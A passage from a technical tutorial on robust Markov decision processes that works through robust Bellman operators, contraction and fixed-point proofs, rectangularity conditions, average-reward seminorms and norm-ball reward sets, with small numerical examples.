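Here $P^\pi$ is the policy's transition matrix, with entries $P^\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) P(s' \mid s,a)$. The vector $\rho^\pi$ holds the worst expected reward at each state. It does not depend on $v$, so we need to compute it only once, and the rest is ordinary policy evaluation with the reward $\rho^\pi$.

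For a fixed policy and known transitions, the operator is affine, meaning it is linear apart from the constant vector $\rho^\pi$, although Gadot and colleagues call it non-linear. The ordinary evaluation operator has the same form.

The amount of computation needed to find $\rho^\pi$ depends on the uncertainty set. For intervals, $\rho^\pi$ is the average of the lower bounds under the policy. For a list of $K$ candidate rewards, it is the smallest of $K$ averages at each state. A polytope requires solving one linear program per state, and norm balls have closed-form solutions.

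To find the fixed point, rearrange $v = \rho^\pi + \gamma P^\pi v$ into $(I - \gamma P^\pi)v = \rho^\pi$ and invert the matrix:

$$v = (I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1} \rho^\pi.$$

The inverse exists because it equals the sum $I + \gamma P^\pi + \gamma^2 (P^\pi)^2 + \dots$, which converges for $\gamma < 1$. Its row for $s$ lists the occupancy of each state when the agent starts in $s$.

For the intervals $[0.5,1]$ at A and $[0,1]$ at B, the worst-reward vector is $(0.5, 0)$, so

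$$\begin{pmatrix} v(A) \\ v(B) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4/3 & 2/3 \\ 2/3 & 4/3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 \\ 1/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Inverting a matrix becomes expensive when there are many states. The alternative is to apply the operator repeatedly, here starting from zero:

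| Iteration | Value in A | Value in B | Distance to the fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 0.042 |

The distance to the fixed point halves at every step, as the modulus of 0.5 guarantees. A stopping rule can use the last step instead of the first, since the remaining distance is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the length of the last step. Iyengar's robust value iteration therefore stops once the last step is shorter than $(1-\gamma)\epsilon/(4\gamma)$, which puts the final iterate within $\epsilon/4$ of the fixed point. The last step in the table has length 0.0625, so at $\gamma = 0.5$ the remaining distance is at most 0.0625, and the true distance is 0.042.

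Replacing the minimum over rewards with a maximum gives an optimistic operator, which contracts by the same proof. It uses the best-reward vector, $(1,1)$, instead of the worst-reward vector, and its fixed point is 2 in both states. An agent that starts in A therefore has a value between $2/3$ and 2 for any true rewards in the intervals.

### Optimisation with known transitions

For fixed $p$, the expression that the agent maximises is affine in $v$. The optimality operator is not affine, because the agent's best probabilities can change with $v$, but it is convex, because it is a maximum of affine functions. Convex optimisation can therefore find the fixed point directly.

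For a finite list of candidates $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the problem is a linear program. Let the adversary at state $s$ mix the candidates with nonnegative weights $\lambda_s(1), \dots, \lambda_s(K)$ that sum to one. By the minimax theorem the adversary can reveal its weights first without changing the result, and the agent can then respond with a single action. The program is

$$\min_{v,\lambda} \sum_s v(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v(s) \ge \sum_k \lambda_s(k)\, r_k(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \ \text{ for all } s, a.$$

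The constraints require $v \ge T_{\mathcal{R}} v$ in every state. Since the operator is monotone, applying it repeatedly to such a $v$ never raises the value in any state, and the iterates converge to the fixed point. The fixed point is therefore the smallest feasible $v$. The weights $\lambda_s$ can differ from state to state, just as the operator's worst reward can.

We can check this with the earlier s-rectangular set, in which exactly one of the actions left and right pays 1 in A, and B pays 0 or 1. The adversary's best weights in A make left and right each pay $1/2$ on average, and in B it chooses a reward of 0. The constraints become $v(A) \ge 0.5 + 0.5\,v(B)$ and $v(B) \ge 0.5\,v(A)$, whose smallest solution is $(2/3, 1/3)$. The agent attains this value by picking left and right with equal probability. Under any deterministic policy, the worst-case reward would be 0 in both states.

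### What changes when the transitions are uncertain

With uncertain transitions, $v$ stays inside the minimum. Suppose the rewards are known to be 1 in A and 0 in B, and an agent in A stays there with an unknown probability $q$ between 0.25 and 0.75, and otherwise moves to B. If A has the higher value, the adversary picks $q = 0.25$. If B has the higher value, it picks $q = 0.75$. The operator at A works out as

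$$1 + 0.5\left[\frac{v(A) + v(B)}{2} - \frac{|v(A) - v(B)|}{4}\right].$$

The absolute value puts a kink in the function, so the operator is no longer affine and one matrix inversion may not be enough to find its fixed point. The operator still contracts by the argument above. The transition probabilities now differ between members, but each member averages the differences $u(s') - v(s')$, so step 2 holds.

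Grand-Clément treats policy evaluation with s-rectangular transitions as a decision problem for the adversary, whose "actions" are the plausible transition probabilities at each state. This leads to a policy iteration method that starts with some plausible transitions, computes the policy's value under them by matrix inversion, finds the worst transitions for that value, and repeats. The error shrinks by at least a factor of $\gamma$ per round. If only the rewards are uncertain, the worst rewards are the same for every $v$, so the method finds the fixed point the first time it uses them.

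Convex optimisation methods are harder to extend to robust MDPs. Grand-Clément notes that the optimality operator for uncertain transitions can be neither convex nor concave in $v$. Iyengar observed that the natural robust counterpart of the linear program for ordinary MDPs is not a convex problem, although value iteration and policy iteration still apply.

A contraction limits the number of iterations but not the computation each one requires. Iyengar found that the extra computation is modest for several common families of transition sets, typically logarithmic in the number of states. It can be much greater when rewards and transitions are both uncertain and the reward depends on the next state, because the expected reward then involves products of two unknowns. In an example from Grand-Clément, the uncertainty is confined to a single state and the set is a polytope, yet finding the worst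 case is NP-hard because it would give the size of the largest clique in a graph (a group of points that are all connected to each other). The example has $\gamma = 0$, so even a single application of the operator is hard.

### Undiscounted average reward

Some tasks, such as running a queue or managing an inventory, have no natural reason to discount the future. The usual objective is then the average reward per step in the long run, written $g$. For a fixed policy and uncertain rewards, the corresponding operator is

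$$T_g v = \rho^\pi - g + P^\pi v.$$

Here $v(s)$ measures how much better or worse it is to start in $s$ than elsewhere. Only differences between the values of states matter, so if $v$ solves $T_g v = v$, adding the same constant to every value gives another solution.

The operator $T_g$ is not a contraction in the sup norm or any other norm, because adding $c$ to every entry of $v$ adds $c$ to every entry of $T_g v$. The two outputs are then as far apart as the two inputs. We can instead measure distance with a seminorm, which obeys the same rules as a norm except that it can be zero for a nonzero vector. The most common one here is the span seminorm, $\max_s x(s) - \min_s x(s)$, which is zero exactly when all entries are equal and therefore ignores constant shifts. As *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) explains, the average-reward operator can contract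 in a seminorm if the decision process has suitable structure.

The A-B example lacks that structure. The agent alternates between the states, so a difference of $(1,-1)$ between two inputs becomes $(-1,1)$ after one step, and these two vectors have the same length under every seminorm. Papers in this area therefore usually assume that the policy's Markov chain is irreducible (every state can be reached from every other) and aperiodic (the visits do not follow a fixed cycle). If the agent instead stayed in its current state with probability 1/4, the difference would become $(-0.5, 0.5)$, half as large.

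Even under these assumptions, the span may not shrink at every step. In a three-state example, A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads to A or stays at C with equal probability. Two value functions that differ by $(0,1,0)$ differ by $(1,0,0)$ after one step and by $(0,0,0.5)$ after two. The span of the difference is 1 at the start, still 1 after one step, and 0.5 after two.

Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal (2025), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, construct a seminorm in which the robust Bellman operator contracts at every step. In an earlier version of the proof, they inferred a one-step contraction in the span from a contraction over several steps, but the three-state example shows that this does not follow.

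They begin with a single transition matrix $P^\pi$. Let $E$ be the matrix whose rows all equal the stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time in each state, and let $Q = P^\pi - E$. All eigenvalues of $Q$ lie strictly inside the unit circle, so there is a norm $\|\cdot\|_Q$ in which $Q$ shrinks every vector by a factor of at most $\alpha < 1$. The seminorm is

$$\|x\|_P = \|Qx\|_Q + \epsilon \min_c \|x - c\mathbf{1}\|_Q, \qquad 0 < \epsilon < 1 - \alpha,$$

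where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. To see that it works, replace $x$ with $P^\pi x$. Since $QP^\pi = Q^2$, the first term becomes $\|Q^2 x\|_Q$, which is at most $\alpha\|Qx\|_Q$. In the second term, take $c$ to be the average of $x$ under the stationary distribution. Then $P^\pi x - c\mathbf{1} = Qx$, so the term is at most $\epsilon\|Qx\|_Q$. Together they are at most $(\alpha + \epsilon)\|x\|_P$, and $\alpha + \epsilon$ is below 1.

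For uncertain rewards and a fixed policy, this is enough, because the vector $\rho^\pi$ and the constant $g$ cancel when one output is subtracted from another, leaving a single known matrix. The resulting worst-case average is the average of $\rho^\pi$ under the stationary distribution. If the interval example is modified so that the agent sometimes stays in its current state, with the same probability in both states, this average is $(0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25$.

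Uncertain transitions are harder because the worst-case transition matrix changes with $v$, so one seminorm has to work for all the plausible matrices. Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal build it from the whole family of these matrices, using the fact that the largest possible growth over many steps stays below 1. *Achieving $\varepsilon^{-2}$ Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (2026) uses a similar construction for an average-reward problem without an adversary. The span does not shrink in one step there, but the paper proves a one-step contraction in a seminorm fitted to the decision process.

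The optimality operator needs stronger assumptions, because the best policy can change from one iteration to the next. Even if every policy on its own eventually visits all states, switching between policies may keep the agent in one part of the state space. Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this operator contracts in another specially built seminorm. They assume a minimum overlap between the states reached under any sequence of deterministic policies, and they limit the size of the uncertainty set.

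## When the fixed points are the worst-case values

Each robust Bellman operator has exactly one fixed point, but so far nothing guarantees that the fixed point is a value the agent can actually get. If $\mathcal{R}$ is closed, bounded and s-rectangular, both fixed points are the worst-case values that the designer wants:

1. For every stationary policy $\pi$, the fixed point of $T^\pi_{\mathcal{R}}$ is the robust value function $v^\pi_{\mathcal{R}}$. A single reward function in $\mathcal{R}$ is the worst one for $\pi$ from every starting state.
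2. The fixed point of $T_{\mathcal{R}}$ is the optimal robust value function $v^*_{\mathcal{R}}(s) = \max_\pi v^\pi_{\mathcal{R}}(s)$, where the maximum is over stationary policies. A stationary policy attains it in every state exactly when $T^\pi_{\mathcal{R}} v^*_{\mathcal{R}} = T_{\mathcal{R}} v^*_{\mathcal{R}}$. We call such a policy greedy.

The proofs below adapt those that Grand-Clément gives for uncertain transitions. They are shorter here because the transitions are known.

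### Evaluating a fixed policy

Let $u$ be the fixed point of $T^\pi_{\mathcal{R}}$. At each state $s$, the operator uses the worst expected reward $\rho^\pi(s)$. Some reward vector in $\mathcal{R}_s$ attains it because $\mathcal{R}$ is closed and bounded. Since $\mathcal{R}$ is s-rectangular, choosing one such vector at each state gives a member of $\mathcal{R}$, which we call $r^\pi$. The policy's expected reward under $r^\pi$ is $\rho^\pi(s)$ in every state, so the ordinary evaluation operator for $r^\pi$ is $T^\pi_{\mathcal{R}}$. Hence $u$ is the ordinary value function of $\pi$ under $r^\pi$.

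It remains to show that no other member of $\mathcal{R}$ gives a lower value from any state. For $r \in \mathcal{R}$, let

$$d_r(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) - \rho^\pi(s)$$

be the amount by which the expected reward at $s$ exceeds the worst one. It is never negative. Let $m^\pi(s,s')$ be the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ when the agent starts in $s$. A value is the sum of the expected rewards weighted by these visits, so

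$$v^\pi_r(s) - u(s) = \sum_{s'} m^\pi(s,s')\, d_r(s') \ge 0.$$

So $u(s)$ is the lowest value from $s$ over all of $\mathcal{R}$, and $r^\pi$ attains this minimum in every state.

The inequality does not use rectangularity. On a coupled set, the fixed point can therefore be too low but never too high.

In the interval example, the reward lies in $[0.5, 1]$ at A and $[0,1]$ at B, and $\gamma = 0.5$. The values are linear in the rewards, so it is enough to check the four corners of the set:

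| Reward in A | Reward in B | Value from A | Value from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4/3 | 5/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The first row has the lowest values from both states, and they equal the fixed point $(2/3, 1/3)$ that we found by inverting a matrix. Since the same reward function is worst from A and from B, averaging the robust values over starting states gives the robust return for any starting distribution. For a uniform start, this return is $1/2$.

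### Choosing the best policy

Now let $v^*$ be the fixed point of $T_{\mathcal{R}}$. In each state, choose action probabilities that attain the maximum in $T_{\mathcal{R}} v^*$. The choice in one state does not restrict the choice in another, so together they form a stationary policy $\pi^*$, with

$$T^{\pi^*}_{\mathcal{R}} v^* = T_{\mathcal{R}} v^* = v^*.$$

This makes $v^*$ the fixed point of $T^{\pi^*}_{\mathcal{R}}$, which by the first part of the theorem is the robust value function of $\pi^*$.

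To see that no stationary policy does better, take any $\pi$. The optimality operator uses the best action probabilities, so

$$v^\pi_{\mathcal{R}} = T^\pi_{\mathcal{R}} v^\pi_{\mathcal{R}} \le T_{\mathcal{R}} v^\pi_{\mathcal{R}}.$$

$T_{\mathcal{R}}$ is monotone, because raising the value of a next state cannot lower the bracketed expression for any action or reward. Applying it to both sides again and again gives

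$$v^\pi_{\mathcal{R}} \le T_{\mathcal{R}} v^\pi_{\mathcal{R}} \le T_{\mathcal{R}}^2 v^\pi_{\mathcal{R}} \le \dots$$

The right-hand side converges to $v^*$, so $v^\pi_{\mathcal{R}} \le v^*$ in every state, and $v^* = v^*_{\mathcal{R}}$. Conversely, if a policy $\pi$ attains $v^*$ everywhere, then $v^*$ is the fixed point of $T^\pi_{\mathcal{R}}$. This gives $T^\pi_{\mathcal{R}} v^* = v^* = T_{\mathcal{R}} v^*$, so $\pi$ is greedy.

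One stationary policy is therefore the best choice from every starting state. A policy that remembers past states and actions does no better, because for any starting distribution it has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy. When the transitions are uncertain, this argument needs further assumptions. Grand-Clément shows that on an s-rectangular set of transitions that is not convex, a history-dependent policy can have a higher worst-case return than any stationary one, because the states an agent has visited are evidence about the transitions.

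### Independent rewards for every action

If $\mathcal{R}$ is sa-rectangular, it contains the reward function $\underline{r}$ that gives every state-action pair its lowest plausible reward, $\underline{r}(s,a)$. Since occupancies are nonnegative, $\underline{r}$ is the adversary's worst reward function for every policy. $T_{\mathcal{R}}$ is then the ordinary Bellman optimality operator for $\underline{r}$. The designer can replace each reward with its lower bound and solve an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy.

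The upper bounds on the rewards have no effect. If one action has a reward between 0.4 and 0.5, another has a reward between 0.3 and 10, and both lead to the same next state, the robust policy takes the first.

Uncertain transitions do not simplify in this way, even on an sa-rectangular set. Grand-Clément points out that the worst transitions depend on the values of the next states, which depend on the policy. Moving to a particular state may be the worst outcome for one policy and the best for another.

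Many reinforcement learning methods store a value for each state-action pair instead of each state. This Q-value is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Its robust version satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = \underline{r}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \max_b Q(s',b).$$

The recursion takes the worst reward for each state-action pair separately, so it gives the optimal robust value when the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular. If the set is only s-rectangular, the recursion solves the problem for a larger, sa-rectangular set.

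### When the best policy has to randomise

The earlier example with one state and two actions shows how large the difference can be. The rewards of the two actions are either $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, and we now set $\gamma = 0.9$. If the agent picks the first action with probability $x$, its robust value is

$$\frac{\min(x,\, 1-x)}{1-\gamma} = 10 \min(x,\, 1-x).$$

The best choice is $x = 1/2$, with a value of 5. Both deterministic policies have a robust value of 0. The Q-value recursion uses a reward of 0 for each action and also gives 0.

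Once the averages of the two candidates are in the set, the adversary's best choice is a reward of $1/2$ for both actions. Under this reward function, both Q-values are $0.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5$. The agent is therefore indifferent between the actions, so we cannot conclude from these Q-values that it has to mix them evenly.

Such ties occur whenever a robust policy has to randomise. For a convex set, Grand-Clément proves strong duality, which means that the designer gets the same value whether the agent or the adversary commits first:

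$$\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} J(\pi, r) = \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \max_\pi J(\pi, r).$$

It follows that some reward function $r^*$ in the set is worst for the optimal robust policy $\pi^*$, and that $\pi^*$ is optimal in the ordinary MDP with reward $r^*$. As in a Nash equilibrium, neither the agent nor the adversary choosing the reward would gain by changing its choice alone. At any state it visits, $\pi^*$ can therefore mix only actions that are equally good under $r^*$. But a policy that uses only these actions need not be robustly optimal, since always taking one of them may give a much lower robust value.

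The agent does not have to mix many actions. Grand-Clément shows for uncertain transitions that if the uncertainty at a state has dimension $d$, some optimal policy uses at most $d+1$ actions there. The same argument works for rewards. If the designer has three candidate reward vectors at a state with 50 actions, the agent needs at most three of those actions.

A designer could avoid randomising by enlarging an s-rectangular set until it is sa-rectangular, but this makes the worst case worse. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) note in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* that s-rectangular sets of transitions limit this pessimism and typically lead to better policies, for example when the designer estimates the set from data.

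### Agents that can see their rewards

The policies in the theorem do not depend on the rewards the agent has received. In the one-state example, an agent that sees its rewards can identify the true candidate after one step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, its expected return is $0.5 + 9 = 9.5$ under either candidate, compared with 5 for the best stationary policy. An agent that knew the reward function from the start would get 10, only 0.5 more than the agent that has to learn it.

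This advantage disappears if $\mathcal{R}$ is convex. Suppose the true reward function is the $r^*$ from strong duality. No agent, even one that knows $r^*$ in advance, can get more than the ordinary optimum under $r^*$, which equals the optimal robust return. So no policy can guarantee more than the best stationary policy, whatever the agent observes.

In the example, adding only the reward function that gives $1/2$ for both actions reduces the best guarantee from 9.5 to 5.

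The fixed point is 5 with or without the averages, so a designer cannot tell from it how much observation would help. An agent that follows the fixed point's greedy policy loses almost half of the value it could guarantee if exactly one of the two candidates must be true, but loses nothing if intermediate rewards are also plausible.

On an sa-rectangular set, observing rewards never improves the guarantee, whether or not the set is convex. This is because the set contains the lowest reward function $\underline{r}$, and no agent can get more than the ordinary optimum under $\underline{r}$.

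### Robust value iteration

To compute the optimal robust value function, start with any $v_0$ and repeat

$$v_{t+1} = T_{\mathcal{R}} v_t.$$

By the contraction property, the error shrinks at least by a factor of $\gamma$ in each round:

$$\|v_t - v^*_{\mathcal{R}}\|_\infty \le \gamma^t \|v_0 - v^*_{\mathcal{R}}\|_\infty.$$

The algorithm can stop once $\|T_{\mathcal{R}} v_t - v_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon(1-\gamma)$, because $v_t$ is then within $\epsilon$ of $v^*_{\mathcal{R}}$ in every state. Grand-Clément shows that this happens after at most

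$$\left\lfloor \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \log \frac{\|v_1 - v_0\|_\infty}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)} \right\rfloor + 1$$

iterations. A policy that attains the maximum in $T_{\mathcal{R}} v_t$ then loses at most $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimal robust value from any state, the same bound as for a known reward.

In the one-state example, each iteration replaces $v$ with $0.5 + 0.9v$. Starting from 0, the values are 0.5, 0.95, 1.355 and so on towards 5. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, the stopping test succeeds after 59 iterations, within the formula's limit of 63. The bound on the policy's loss is 0.18, but the actual loss is 0. With a single state, the next-state value is the same for both actions, so the even mixture is already the best choice in the first iteration.

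Each iteration requires solving a max-min problem at every state. For a finite list of reward vectors, this is a small linear program, and for sa-rectangular sets it only requires comparing actions. Ho and colleagues studied the harder version with uncertain transitions and reduced it to a few simpler projection problems for several s-rectangular families of sets. Their method was several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP.

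Robust policy iteration instead alternates between computing the robust value of the current policy and choosing a policy greedy for that value. Its error also shrinks by at least a factor of $\gamma$ per round. Grand-Clément expects it to need much more computation than value iteration when the transitions are uncertain, because each evaluation amounts to solving an MDP for the adversary. With uncertain rewards, each evaluation only requires computing the worst expected rewards and solving one system of linear equations.

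Value iteration approaches $v^*_{\mathcal{R}}$ without necessarily reaching it. For sa-rectangular rewards, exact methods for ordinary MDPs apply directly. For sa-rectangular transitions, Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* that, for a fixed discount factor, the number of rounds of policy iteration is at most polynomial in the number of states and actions. Each round needs an exact robust evaluation of the current policy, which they show how to do efficiently for balls in the 1-norm and the sup norm. For Euclidean balls, this evaluation is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots reaches a given integer, a problem whose complexity has been open since 1976.

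### Operators on sets of value functions

The robust operators keep only the worst outcome in each state. Li, Adjé and colleagues (2022), in *Set-based Value Operators for Non-stationary and Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, keep all of them. Their operator takes a set $\mathcal{V}$ of value functions and applies the ordinary operator to every member under every plausible reward. Their paper uses costs and allows uncertain transitions. For rewards and a fixed policy, the operator is

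$$G^\pi(\mathcal{V}) = \{\, T^\pi_r v : v \in \mathcal{V},\ r \in \mathcal{R} \,\},$$

where $T^\pi_r$ is the ordinary evaluation operator for the reward $r$.

The Hausdorff distance between two closed and bounded sets is the largest distance from a member of either set to the other set. $G^\pi$ is a contraction in this distance with modulus $\gamma$. For any member $T^\pi_r v$ of $G^\pi(\mathcal{V})$, let $v'$ be the closest point to $v$ in a second set $\mathcal{V}'$. Then $T^\pi_r v'$ belongs to $G^\pi(\mathcal{V}')$, and its distance from $T^\pi_r v$ is at most $\gamma\|v - v'\|_\infty$. Banach's theorem also applies to closed and bounded sets with this distance, so $G^\pi$ has a unique fixed-point set.

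In the interval example, this set is the rectangle $[2/3, 2] \times [1/3, 2]$, where the first coordinate is the value from A and the second is the value from B. Its lowest corner, $(2/3, 1/3)$, is the robust value function.

The rectangle contains the value function for every fixed reward in the intervals, but also points that no fixed reward can produce. One is $(2/3, 2)$, which requires rewards of $(0.5, 1)$ at even time steps and $(1, 0)$ at odd ones, so that an agent starting in A always gets the lowest reward and an agent starting in B always gets the highest.

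The fixed-point set also describes value iteration when the reward function changes between iterations. Switching between the rewards $(0.5,1)$ and $(1,0)$ can make the values alternate between $(2/3, 2)$ and $(2, 1/3)$ forever. Li and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of rewards from $\mathcal{R}$, the distance from the values to the fixed-point set goes to zero. The robust value function is therefore a lower bound on the values in the limit.

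The lowest values in different states may come from different members of the fixed-point set. Li and colleagues give a sufficient condition they call containment, which requires that, for every $v$, one parameter choice attains the minimum in all states and one attains the maximum in all states. Under this condition, the fixed point of $T^\pi_{\mathcal{R}}$ belongs to the fixed-point set and is its lowest element.

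Every closed and bounded s-rectangular set satisfies containment, but so do some coupled sets. Suppose the rewards in A and B are always equal and can take any value from 0 to 1. This coupled set satisfies containment because $(0,0)$ is worst in both states and $(1,1)$ is best in both. The coupled set $\{(1,0),(0,1)\}$ does not satisfy containment, and the robust operator's fixed point $(0,0)$ lies outside the fixed-point set.

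A similar operator for choosing policies applies the ordinary optimality operator under each plausible reward. Li and colleagues show that, for convex sets that satisfy containment, the optimal robust value function is the worst element of this operator's fixed-point set.

Convexity matters here because this operator lets the agent choose its action after learning the reward function. In the one-state example with two candidate reward functions, the agent always gets a reward of 1, and the fixed-point set contains only the value 10. If the candidates' averages are also included, the fixed-point set becomes the interval from 5 to 10, and its lowest element is the robust value, 5. One of the paper's theorems omits convexity from its assumptions, but the two-candidate example shows that it is necessary. The corollary that follows the theorem does include it.

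### In what sense rectangularity is necessary

Containment can hold without rectangularity. For uncertain transitions, however, *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows that s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets are the only ones on which dynamic programming can evaluate policies for every reward function.

Grand-Clément's notes prove a version for optimal policies that uses the convex hull of the set, meaning the set together with all weighted averages of its members. The convex hull is s-rectangular if and only if, for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors, the robust operator's fixed point, averaged over starting states, equals the optimal worst-case return over the convex hull.

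The proof that rectangularity is necessary sets $\gamma = 0$, so only the first reward counts. The rewards are chosen so that taking each action with equal probability is optimal in every state. When the initial state is uniformly distributed, the robust return is the minimum of a sum over states, while the recursion gives the sum of each state's minimum. These can be equal only if a single member of the uncertainty set attains all the minima. If this holds for every choice of rewards, the set's convex hull must be a product over states.

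The uncertainty set itself need not be a product. Suppose two states each have one unknown transition probability, which is either 0 or 1. The four possible combinations form an s-rectangular set. Adding the combination $(1/2, 1/2)$ makes the set non-rectangular but changes no minimum, because a linear function on a square always has a minimum at a corner.

Rectangularity is also necessary for one policy to be best from every starting state. Grand-Clément proves that, with at least two states and two actions, a closed, bounded and convex set of transitions must be s-rectangular to have such a policy for all rewards and discount factors. For the policy always to be deterministic as well, the set's convex hull must be sa-rectangular.

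For some transition sets that are not rectangular, the fixed points are still the worst-case values whenever the reward does not depend on the next state. Suppose two states share the same unknown distribution over next states. The worst distribution for both is the one with the lowest average next-state value, so requiring them to share a distribution does not change the worst case. If the reward also depends on the next state, the two states may have different worst distributions.

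Grand-Clément and colleagues call such sets weakly tractable. They prove that, for several known families, a set's worst-case values equal those of the smallest rectangular set containing it. A designer who adopts one of these families to avoid the pessimism of rectangular sets therefore gets values that are just as pessimistic.

These theorems let the rewards vary freely while the transitions are uncertain. For uncertain rewards and a fixed policy, the formula from the first proof implies that $v^\pi_r(s) - u(s)$ is zero only if $d_r$ is zero at every state the policy can reach from $s$. So the fixed point equals the robust value from $s$ exactly when one member of $\mathcal{R}$ attains the worst expected reward at all of these states.

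This condition is much weaker than rectangularity. If all rewards are revenues in a foreign currency and only the exchange rate is uncertain, the lowest plausible rate is the worst case in every state, and the recursion is exact. If some rewards are costs in that currency, a low rate lowers the reward in some states and raises it in others, so the condition can fail.

### Uncertain rewards and transitions together

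Sometimes both the rewards and the transitions are unknown. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the set of plausible pairs $(r, P)$, and let the reward $r(s,a,s')$ depend on the next state. Only the expected reward matters to the agent, so we can replace each pair with $(\hat{r}, P)$, where

$$\hat{r}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, r(s,a,s').$$

Grand-Clément calls the set of these new pairs the effective uncertainty set. If this set is closed, bounded, convex and s-rectangular, the robust operators give the worst-case values as before, and some stationary policy is optimal among all policies.

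The effective set is closed, bounded and s-rectangular whenever $\mathcal{U}$ is, but it can be nonconvex even when $\mathcal{U}$ is convex, because $\hat{r}$ multiplies uncertain rewards by uncertain transition probabilities. In Grand-Clément's example, an action leads to a second state with probability $\lambda$, and the reward for that move is also $\lambda$. If the state doesn't change, the reward is zero. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the original pairs form a straight line, but the expected reward is $\lambda^2$, so the effective pairs $(\lambda^2, \lambda)$ form a curve. The midpoint of the endpoints $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ is not on the curve, because a probability of $1/2$ gives an expected reward of $1/4$, not $1/2$.

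Even without convexity, the fixed points give the robust value of each stationary policy and identify the best one, because one member of an s-rectangular effective set attains the minimum in every state. But strong duality can fail, and a policy with memory may then have a higher worst-case value than the best stationary policy. This problem does not arise if the reward does not depend on the next state, because $\hat{r}$ is then the same as $r$. Grand-Clément observes that most papers on joint uncertainty make this assumption.

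Evaluating even one policy can be NP-hard, as mentioned earlier. Grand-Clément's proof starts from a graph of $n$ points. From a starting state, the agent moves to point $j$ with an unknown probability $x_j$ and then receives no further reward. Let $M$ be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of connected points and 0 elsewhere. The reward for moving to $j$ is $-(Mx)_j$, minus the total probability of the points connected to $j$. The expected reward is therefore $-x^\top M x$. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, its minimum over all probability vectors $x$ is

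$$-1 + \frac{1}{\omega},$$

where $\omega$ is the size of the largest clique. If the largest clique is a triangle, the adversary spreads the probability evenly over its three points, and the worst-case return is $-2/3$. If the graph has connections but no triangle, it is $-1/2$. Computing the worst case is therefore as hard as finding $\omega$, even though the set of plausible pairs is convex and s-rectangular.

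In this construction, the same unknown vector $x$ determines both the rewards and the transitions. If each $r(s,a,s')$ instead has its own interval, independent of the transitions, then its lower bound is the worst reward whatever the transition probabilities are. Fixing the rewards at these bounds leaves a robust problem in which only the transitions are uncertain.

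## Norm-ball reward sets and policy regularisation

When only the rewards are uncertain, evaluating a policy reduces to finding the worst expected reward $\rho^\pi(s)$ at each state. For a norm ball around a nominal reward function, this number has a short formula. The formula resembles the penalties that many reinforcement learning algorithms subtract to keep a policy random, and several papers have concluded that those penalties protect an agent against wrong rewards.

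### Closed forms for rectangular balls

Let $r_0$ be the nominal reward function. At each state $s$, the reward error can be any vector $e$ with one entry per action and $\|e\|_p \le \alpha_s$. Errors at different states are chosen independently, so the reward set is s-rectangular. The adversary cannot change the nominal part of the expected reward, so it minimises $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, e(a)$.

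Write $\pi_s$ for the vector of action probabilities at $s$, and choose $q$ so that $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The $q$-norm is then the dual norm of the $p$-norm, and Hölder's inequality gives

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, e(a) \ge -\|e\|_p\, \|\pi_s\|_q \ge -\alpha_s \|\pi_s\|_q.$$

For $1 < p < \infty$, the adversary reaches this bound by setting $e(a) = -\alpha_s \left(\pi(a \mid s)/\|\pi_s\|_q\right)^{q-1}$, which lowers the more probable actions by more. The robust evaluation operator is therefore the ordinary one minus a penalty:

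$$(T^\pi_{\mathcal{R}} v)(s) = (T^\pi_{r_0} v)(s) - \alpha_s \|\pi_s\|_q.$$

Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, prove this for every $p$, including $1$ and $\infty$. With $p = 1$, the penalty is the radius $\alpha_s$ times the largest action probability, because the adversary lowers only the reward of the most likely action. With $p = \infty$, the adversary can lower every reward by $\alpha_s$, so the penalty is $\alpha_s$ for every policy. With $p = 2$, the penalty for an agent that chooses evenly among 100 actions is a tenth of the penalty for one that always takes the same action.

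If each reward instead has its own interval of radius $\alpha_{s,a}$, the set is sa-rectangular and the penalty is the average radius under the policy, $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \alpha_{s,a}$. Randomising gives the agent no advantage, as on any sa-rectangular set.

### How the robust policy spreads its choices

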